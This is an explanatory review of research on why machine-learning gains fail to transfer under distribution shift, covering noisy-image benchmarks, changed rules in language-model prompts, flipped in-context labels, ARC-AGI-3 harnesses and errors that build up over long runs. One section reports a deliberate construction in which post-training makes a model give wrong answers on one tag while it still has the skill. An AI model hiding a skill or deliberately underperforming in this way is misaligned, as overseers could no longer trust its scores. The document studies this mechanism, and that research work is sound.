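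The study also tested large vision-language models, the newest from 2024, without further training. They averaged 82% on the constructed datasets and 32% on the real ones. Broad pretraining did not replace task-specific training for tissue slides, where several of these models scored close to chance.

### Stronger versions of the same shift

A gain can also disappear when the same shift becomes a little stronger. Li and colleagues made ten noisy versions of a set of handwritten digits, raising the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08 at each level on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They trained models on clean digits and level 1, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods intended to generalise to new domains. For each method, they took the three models that did best at level 4 and tested them at higher levels.

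| Network | Training | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral Decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

On the larger network, ordinary training and Spectral Decoupling showed no useful difference at level 4 but were 22 points apart at level 6. Mixup, which trains on blends of images, was far better than ordinary training on the small network and far worse on the large one, so an advantage may not carry over to another network either.

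The level 4 scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used that level to pick the models. But this selection can't explain falls of 30 points or more, and they saw similar reversals in model rankings on photographs they had darkened to imitate poor light.

Their explanation is that models can reach the same accuracy by using different image features. Maps of which pixels affected the predictions showed that an ordinary model relied on small local details, which the noise wiped out, while the best model at the highest noise level relied more on the overall shape. Local details remain useful until the noise covers them, so performance under mild noise gives little warning of the collapse. The maps cover a few examples and don't prove the cause.

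After adaptation to a new task, CLIP was often nearly perfect on the source data, but it could lose more accuracy than models trained from scratch under a mild shift of a kind that was rare in its pretraining data. Further training on data with that shift made CLIP considerably more robust. However, training on strongly shifted data did not always protect against weaker shifts and sometimes reduced accuracy under them.

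### Training that changes which behaviour appears

In all these failures, the model can't find the right answer in the target. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a failure in which the model still has the skill but doesn't use it. Its experiments concern post-training, when developers adjust a language model after its main training.

The researchers first trained a model on example answers from two imaginary characters, Alice and Bob. Both receive the same multiple-choice questions, each with one of two tags. Alice answers correctly when she sees tag A. When she sees tag B, she gives the next letter after the correct one, so that C becomes D and D becomes A. Bob does the reverse. The model learns to imitate a mixture of the two:

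P(answer) = w × P(answer from Alice) + (1 − w) × P(answer from Bob)

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then uses only questions with tag A. Alice earns more reward there, so her share w rises. If the underlying skill is c, accuracy should be about cw with tag A and c(1 − w) with tag B. With c = 92% and w = ½, that gives 46% on both tags, and with w = 1 it gives 92% and 0%. The results for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, fit this closely:

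| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tag A, used in training | 46.4% | 91.8% |
| Tag B, not used | 44.3% | 0.0% |

In an earlier version of the experiment, the characters refused to answer when given the "wrong" tag. Refusing might be an unusually easy way to do badly, so the researchers repeated the test with shifted letters. A model has to know the correct letter to give the next one every time, so the score of zero does not reflect a loss of knowledge.

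The researchers put both behaviours into the model on purpose. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an abstract on the same mechanism, states that the construction is deliberately simple and may not closely resemble natural failures. It shows that rewards on one set of inputs can lower accuracy on another even when the questions are identical, but it does not estimate how often ordinary post-training does this. To estimate this, researchers would need to find such mixtures in models that nobody had trained to contain them.

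### Why gains fail to transfer

A developer who sees a gain vanish could be looking at any of several problems, and they leave different traces in the scores.

| Reason | Trace in the scores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model only became more accurate in general | Target accuracy rises, effective robustness doesn't | Strong for images: Taori and colleagues, Miller and colleagues |
| The method protects against one kind of change | Gains on corruptions but not on new photographs | Strong for ImageNet models up to 2020, with exceptions such as paintings |
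| The test left a shortcut intact | Target accuracy rises with source accuracy, then falls when the correlation breaks | Proofs, audits of benchmarks and the question-answering study |
| A stronger shift removed the feature in use | The ranking of models changes between neighbouring levels | Li and colleagues, on artificial shifts |
| Training selected a behaviour tied to the source | Source accuracy rises while target accuracy falls on the same questions | A deliberate construction |
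| The right answer changed | Source accuracy can become a poor guide, and only target labels confirm the cause | WhyShift's weak correlations |

More varied training data might help with several of these problems, and a better test would expose the surviving shortcut. Neither removes the last problem, which the joint-error term in the domain-adaptation bound describes.

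## Experiments that change a rule or the meaning of a word

Researchers who change a rule on purpose know that the right answers have changed, which they would have to work out afterwards if a model did badly on natural data. They usually take a task that a model does well, keep its inputs and most of its wording, and change only the rule that determines the right answer. If accuracy falls by more than the difficulty of the new rule can explain, part of the model's skill depended on the old rule.

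Most of these experiments use language models, because one sentence in the prompt (the text that a user gives the model) can change a rule. This limits what the results show, since an announced change is much easier to handle than an unannounced one.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested 11 tasks in this way in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including two-digit addition. The left-hand digit counts tens in base 10 and nines in base 9, so in base 9 a column carries when it reaches nine. The procedure of adding columns and carrying stays the same. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is one nine and two left over.

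They write a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an answer y under conditions w, such as the number base. Their tests keep f and change w. A model that has learned f in general should do about as well as before, while one that has learned only the usual version should do worse.

A model could also fail because it didn't understand the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. The table shows the results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

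| Base | Sums, answered directly | Sums, step by step | Easier check question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 passed the base-9 check 90% of the time, so misinterpreting base 9 can't explain most of its wrong sums. The cause is less clear for Anthropic's Claude. When it answered directly, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 0.2% under the new rule, but it failed more than half of the check questions, so it may not have interpreted the rule correctly.

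GPT-4 did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the training text probably contained far more examples of them. Wu and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of something like memorisation.

GPT-4 also did worse on other tasks when the rule changed. These scores are for step-by-step answers.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule, score |
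|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Checking whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Placing objects on a map | North and south swap | 98.0% | 71.0% |
| Placing objects on a map | All directions turn by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |

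Guessing gives 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 performed close to chance, even though it correctly answered every check question about the new starting positions. Its performance fell much less on the logic task.

One objection is that the new versions are simply harder. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that a model may need two steps to name a note in a transposed melody if it first recalls the tune in its usual key. Extra digits seem unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points in two-digit addition, but the objection is more plausible for the melodies. People might also struggle with unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could cope if they had enough time, but this is a hypothesis they did not test.

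Worked examples closed most of the gap between base-9 and base-10 arithmetic, shrinking it from 60 points to about 12. GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy in base 9 was 48.1% with one example in the prompt, 79.7% with four, and 88.4% with 16. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, but the size of the reduction seems at least as important, because it suggests that GPT-4 could carry out much of the procedure once something prompted it to do so.

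These scores are for models from 2023 and can't be assumed to hold for current reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests newer models but uses "counterfactual" in another sense. Its harder questions require a model to work backwards from what a program did before working out what would have happened under a change. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when they only had to apply a given change, but scored less than half when they also had to work backwards. The programming language keeps its usual rules, so the results don't show whether these models would cope with lists that start at 1.

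### Redefined symbols and words

A prompt can also change what a word or symbol means. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, Redefine, has 1,244 items. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the choices. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every item they sampled.

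In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but in more than half of the families the largest model scored 50% or less. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models have learned the usual meanings more firmly and so rely less on the prompt. The trends were noisy, though, and most of the models had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

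*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) comes closest to a direct repeat on reasoning models. It reran the contest's tasks, including Redefine, on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and varied how long the models reasoned. On most tasks, accuracy stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, although the trends were mixed in the group that includes Redefine. Longer reasoning therefore didn't generally make these models fall back on what they had memorised. Because the paper varied reasoning length rather than model size, it neither confirms nor refutes the original trend, which is best treated as a finding about models from 2023 and earlier.

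Redefining a word in a prompt can work but still be easy to disrupt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model without long reasoning, to interpret one word as another, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words. In their running example, they tell the model to read "letter" as "mouse" and then have it complete the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

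They then put one more sentence between the instruction and the question. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" in its new sense, changed almost nothing, but "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model prefer "mouse" again. A sentence that implied the opposite redefinition also reversed the preference. Such sentences had very little effect when the prompt contained no redefinition, so the effect depended on how the sentence related to the instruction.

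Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model weighs an instruction against later evidence instead of applying it as a fixed rule. However, reading "letter" as "mouse" doesn't give "mouse" a new meaning, so both words are acceptable endings to the sentence about the cat. The experiment measures which word the model prefers, and a return to "mouse" isn't a mistake. Redefine is a stricter test in this respect because only one of its two answers fits the new definition.

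### Whether a stated change is a Y|X shift

A statistician could object that none of these experiments contains a Y|X shift. If the instruction is part of the input, the right answer to "add 45 and 36 in base 9" is 82 both before and during the experiment. Only the frequency of such prompts changes, which makes this a covariate shift.

As with contract type in the loan example, whether P(Y|X) changes depends on what X includes. If X is only the sum, P(Y|X) changes between users who count in base 10 and users who count in base 9, but if X also includes the base, w, it stays fixed. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues treat w as a separate variable, writing the data distribution as P(y|x, w)P(x|w)P(w).

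The objection is correct. The proof about newsletters and spam does not apply to a stated change, because the prompt contains the information that the spam filter lacked. A wrong answer therefore shows that the model failed to use information it had. But a perfect score would not show that the model can handle an unannounced change. If a user asked for 45 + 36 in base 9 without mentioning the base, even a model with perfect base-9 arithmetic would have no reason to answer 82.

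The experiments are still useful because many real changes reach a model through its prompt. McKenzie and colleagues mention models that look up documents newer than their training data. A search might return an article about Messi's move to Inter Miami, but a model that relied on its training instead of the article would still name Paris Saint-Germain as his club.

Other changes are neither announced nor completely hidden. The model gets evidence about the new rule and has to infer it.

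### Rules shown only by examples

Through in-context learning, a language model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used this to test whether models would adopt a reversed rule. Their prompts contained 16 examples of each label. In the flipped film-review task, favorable reviews were labeled "negative" and unfavorable ones "positive", and the model then had to label a new review.

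Wei and colleagues scored the answers against the usual labels, so a low score with flipped labels means that the model followed the examples. Averaged over six tasks with two labels each, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with normal examples and 22.5% when every example's label was flipped. The older GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it. They concluded that the ability to override familiar meanings emerges only in large models.

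They also compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after training to follow instructions. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM never did worse than guessing. Whether instruction training makes models keep using familiar labels probably depends on how the training is done, because text-davinci-002, which switched readily, belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

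It isn't obvious which behaviour is better. Suppose that 5% of the labels in an ordinary prompt are wrong, that 95% are wrong in a flipped one, and that one prompt in 1,000 is flipped. Each wrong label multiplies the odds that the prompt is flipped by 95/5 = 19, so three in a row raise those odds from about 1 in 1,000 to almost 7 to 1. After 32 flipped examples, there is little doubt that the prompt is flipped. But the person who wrote it might want the last review labelled by the same rule, or might have mixed up the labels by accident, in which case following the examples would be wrong. A developer worried about corrupted examples could reasonably prefer Flan-PaLM.

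Later studies weaken the claim about size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than PaLM's 540 billion. But in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed inverted labels for only 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, which is close to guessing. That paper also reports a "semantic override" rate of exactly zero, but the rate could not be anything else, because the paper counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and its opposite.

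Later work better supports the finding that familiar labels make a reversed rule harder to learn. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. Whether a model learns the reversed rule seems to depend on the task and the number of examples as well as its size.

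### Rules discovered by acting in ARC-AGI-3

In the flipped-label tests, the prompt contains all the evidence about the rule, but in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of simple video games, a model has to act to get evidence. The games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, a player can press one of up to five keys, select a cell or undo the last move, depending on the game. In the prompt, the model is told that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

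The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they looked for one program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

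The score measures how efficiently a model learns. For each completed level,

level score = [min(1.15, human actions / model's actions)]²

so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. The baseline is roughly the middle result among the people who finished that level on their first attempt. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Models have to stop once they use five times the human number of actions.

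Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

According to the April version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the March 2026 release, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model would score 0.50% if it finished the first level of about four of the 55 test games as efficiently as the human baseline and finished no other levels.

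Six months later, these scores were badly out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting the same two scores on 28 October 2026.

### Why Astra has two scores

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. Here, the harness also controls what information the model keeps from one turn to the next.

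ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long histories so the model can keep using them. A model on the Standard harness may work out what a key does, fail to write it down, and have to work it out again.

OpenAI had already made this case for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction tripled the model's score. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

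Memory also seems to have mattered more for Astra than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

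The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score is probably more informative about whether a model can infer unfamiliar rules at all, because losing track of a rule is different from failing to find it.

The foundation has reasons to be wary of high scores. In an earlier test, researchers at Duke University designed a harness around a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another, so the gain did not transfer. The Provider Adapter handles memory in a general way, which makes this problem less likely. It is harder to rule out that a high score comes from training on similar puzzles. On the older ARC puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for each colour in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code, which suggests that its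 training data included many such puzzles. A developer could also train a model on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation keeps its test games private and made them unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of such training.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would show that a model can learn new rules, but not that it can handle a conceptual shift. The benchmark excludes the familiar meanings that a model would have to set aside in such a shift, and its later levels build on earlier ones instead of overturning them. A more direct test would let a model learn to use a key over several levels and then change what the key does without warning.

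### A concept that splits in HappyFaces

Every experiment so far has had a rule that its designers could use to mark answers right or wrong. Model splintering is different because the features that used to define a concept stop occurring together, and the old examples don't show which one mattered. Aligned AI, a company Stuart Armstrong co-founded, released the HappyFaces benchmark in 2022 to test image classifiers on a small version of this problem.

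The labelled training set contains pictures of smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and sad faces with the word "SAD" written across them. A classifier could get a perfect training score by learning to read either the expression or the word. Developers may also use unlabelled pictures, some of which show a smiling face with "SAD" or a sad face with "HAPPY".

The test set contains such conflicting pictures too. Suppose that they make up half of it.

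| What the classifier uses | Training accuracy | Test accuracy if "happy" means the expression | Test accuracy if "happy" means the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Word | 100% | 50% | 100% |

A single classifier can't do well in both test columns, and there is no good reason to count only one of them. Succeeding on HappyFaces therefore requires producing two classifiers, one for each feature, without labels that distinguish the features. Ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that uses whichever feature is easier to learn, with no indication that there was another.

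A developer who has found both classifiers still needs to know which one the user wanted, and can find out by asking the user to label one smiling face marked "SAD", much as one labelled newsletter was enough for the spam filter.

Waterbirds, an older dataset, looks similar to HappyFaces. Classifiers must separate land birds from water birds, which usually appear against a matching background. A few labelled pictures have mismatched backgrounds, and these show that the label depends on the bird, not the background. The labelled data in HappyFaces has no such exceptions. Removing the mismatched pictures from the labelled data in Waterbirds would make an equally ambiguous test with more natural pictures.

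HappyFaces is much simpler than the cases that motivated it. It has two features, both easy to see, and its designers knew in advance how the concept would split. In the heart-transplant example from Franklin and colleagues, few people had any reason to list the signs of death separately before surgeons could make one occur without the others.

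## Experiments on errors that accumulate within one run

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the rule or the meaning of a word. A language model can also cause a shift itself during a long task, because its mistakes become part of its input.

A mistake can carry over into later answers, as when a bookkeeper correctly adds new payments to a wrong total. Earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely, which is called self-conditioning. The two effects are easy to confuse because both produce long stretches of wrong answers.

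### The constant-accuracy model

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. The chance of getting t steps right in a row is then p^t. Setting this to one half gives the horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Horizon, in steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that ever smaller gains in accuracy can therefore produce exponential growth in the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, and raising it to 99.75% doubles it again. On a benchmark of short questions, the same progress would seem to be slowing down.

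The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Falling accuracy would shorten the horizon, and self-correction would lengthen it. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined the errors that models make in long sums at certain positions that involve a carry. For some models, these errors seemed to occur independently and with a fixed probability, as the formula assumes, but for others they did not.

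### The running-sum test

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user gives one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The user's words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the facts, so poor planning or missing knowledge can't explain a failure.

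They ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, without letting them write out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made one in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy that made a mistake within 15 turns in half of its runs would be right about 95.5% of the time on every turn, including the first.

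The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Accuracy slipped when they had to keep a running total, and it fell much faster when they also had to look up each number.

### Telling self-conditioning from long context

Accuracy might fall because the transcript grows longer or because it contains more mistakes, and the two normally happen together. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and then measured accuracy on turn 100.

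If every earlier answer is correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from the longer context. If accuracy on the same turn falls further as the share of wrong earlier answers rises, context length can't explain the further drop, because the length hasn't changed.

The scoring also excludes inherited errors. Suppose the true total is 57, the transcript gives 60, and the next word is worth −32. An answer of 28 counts as correct because the model updated the stated total correctly.

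Both effects appeared. With an error-free history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Greater size largely removed the long-context problem, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of in-context learning. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its input, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The same tendency helps a model pick up an unfamiliar rule from examples. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

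One possible flaw is that the test would mark a model wrong if it noticed the error and went back to the true total, answering 25 instead of 28. This probably explains little of the result, because without written working even the large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn, and so could hardly have recalculated a total from 100.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) supports the distinction with a different task. In its experiments, changing whether earlier items in a model's long answer were correct affected later items, and length had a separate effect. Errors across the whole answer mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten items, so removing only the most recent mistakes might not help much.

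### Remedies in the running-sum test

| Remedy | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and the three large models | Longer runs, but self-conditioning remained |
| Checking the total on every turn | Gemma 3 with written reasoning | Early gain, then a sharper collapse |
| Checking the total on every turn | Qwen3 with thinking | Almost no change |
| Majority vote over several answers | Gemma 3 12B | Slight gain |
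| Showing only the latest turns | Gemma 3 12B | Clear gain, larger with fewer turns |
| Thinking before answering | Qwen3 with thinking | No self-conditioning at turn 100 |

Self-checking failed partly because it was another long calculation. Gemma 3 used up its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process, and Qwen3 made arithmetic mistakes while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for AI agents, similarly reports that, in general, self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

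The weak result for voting is more surprising. If three votes were independent and each wrong 1% of the time, at least two would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, which would raise the horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300. But in the running-sum test, all the votes came from the same model reading the same transcript, so mistakes in the transcript could bias them all in the same direction.

Voting works much better when each step has a fresh context. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a separate agent handled each step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The system took votes on every step, discarded answers that showed signs of unreliability, and completed more than a million steps without an error.

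Showing the model only its latest turns suits the running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the next word. With only the last ten turns, a model can't recognise an item from 300 steps ago. It also can't correct an error inherited from an earlier total, because the words needed to recalculate the total are gone.

*LEAD* (2026) found that splitting a task into isolated steps improved reliability more than shortening the context did. Its method keeps a little nearby context so that the model can still correct errors. For tasks that need a long memory, *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes replacing old text with summaries. A mistake in a summary could still carry over into everything that follows.

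Thinking was the most successful remedy. The Qwen3 thinking models, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering, were equally accurate on turn 100 however many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Asking Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the transcript may have helped.

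Thinking also let models handle many more steps within a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are from 2025, and the developers have since released newer models. The figures also don't measure self-conditioning across turns, and a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel rather than one after another.

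### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Sinha and colleagues' claim that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning is too broad. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and then asked for a new solution. The table shows the models' accuracy on 132 difficult science questions.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
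|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 13.2% |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that had seemed immune in the running-sum test. The results probably differ because the errors contain different things. A model has no reason to add the next number incorrectly just because an earlier total was wrong, but it may follow the reasoning in a wrong solution to the same problem. In a number puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions produced without it. Longer input alone can't explain the lower accuracy, since correct drafts generally raised it.

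Stronger models' scores fell less. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the largest drop was about six percentage points for GPT-5 and four for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini's scores were already close to 100% on some sets.

Many of the drafts came from other models, so most of these tests don't show how a model reacts to its own errors. In one experiment that did, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its previous answer, while the accuracy of majority voting over independent answers from the same model steadily improved.

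Telling the models that a draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Some, such as the Nemotron models, recovered when they identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored far below its normal level. Further training GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error raised its accuracy with one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of ten mathematics problems. It had scored 51.9% without a draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

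More specific feedback may help. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence that language models can often correct an error once told where it is, even though they struggle to find it themselves.

### Adding text to a 400-step ledger

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested several abilities within the same run. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Its answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in the transcript.

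The count was correct in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, and Serval got the same result on a second machine. Adding 1 to the previous line is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding it, so this is consistent with the running-sum result.

Duplicate recognition got worse, with the chance of a first error rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. This was partly because later steps were harder, since a repeat from 150 or 300 records earlier can only occur late in a run. For repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it reported new codes as duplicates in 1 of 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 cases after it.

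Serval then looked only at steps with no earlier mistake of any sort in the transcript. Duplicate errors still became more frequent after step 200, although there were only five of these late errors on each machine. So an error rate that rises during a run is not enough to show self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same turn under different artificial histories.

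The count was easily disrupted when Serval added text before each record. A block of irrelevant text led to a counting error in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on the sums. A list of the codes seen so far, meant to help, reduced duplicate errors by about three quarters. It also led to a counting error in every run, which a developer who measured only duplicate recognition would have missed.

Most of the resulting wrong lines may not have been new mistakes. When Serval changed one count to be 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It correctly added 1 on each later line, so those steps would count as correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure. Such inheritance of an earlier error can ruin a run without any self-conditioning.

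A reminder of the correct count before every record prevented the damage:

| Text added before each record, over 200 steps | Runs with a counting error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and neutral filler | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text, with the correct count once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

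The filler was as long as the reminder, so the extra length doesn't explain the benefit. A single reminder was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again.

The reminders came from a program that had the correct count. If an agent's software can count records reliably, the model doesn't need to count them. Reminders are more interesting for information that ordinary software can't track as easily, such as which of a customer's requests are still open, but those reminders could be wrong. The study also tested only a trivial count on one model family, with no thinking.

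### A calculation with 196 dependent steps

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a more demanding calculation that tolerates no errors. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b carry out MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by updating four large numbers over 64 rounds. This required 196 calls to software tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to pass them the right numbers in the right order.

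If each call is 99% accurate, the constant-accuracy model predicts that 14% of runs will succeed. Pai and Xian report 21 correct results from 34 completed runs, or 62%, which would require a constant accuracy of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs on the same provider never produced a result, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. That rate is probably too low, since some of the 71 were development runs stopped early, but the 62% rate leaves out many real failures.

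In failed runs, a single mistake usually made everything after it wrong, so most of the errors were again inherited from an earlier one. The mistakes also clustered. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and no successful run did. A constant, independent error rate would not produce this pattern.

Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Without that reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that removing old reasoning protects a model from its own mistakes. One difference between the tasks is that a running sum requires the model to keep track of only the last total, while MD5 requires it to keep track of four numbers, their order and the current round.

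Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the model still failed when Pai and Xian moved the same reasoning into its ordinary messages. The model may depend on having its reasoning in the format it was trained with, in which case the best way to handle old reasoning could differ between models.

In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and did the arithmetic, with three votes on each operation. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors. It did not help when the first copy passed on the wrong number, because all three votes were then based on the same wrong input.

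### Conversations that start from a wrong guess

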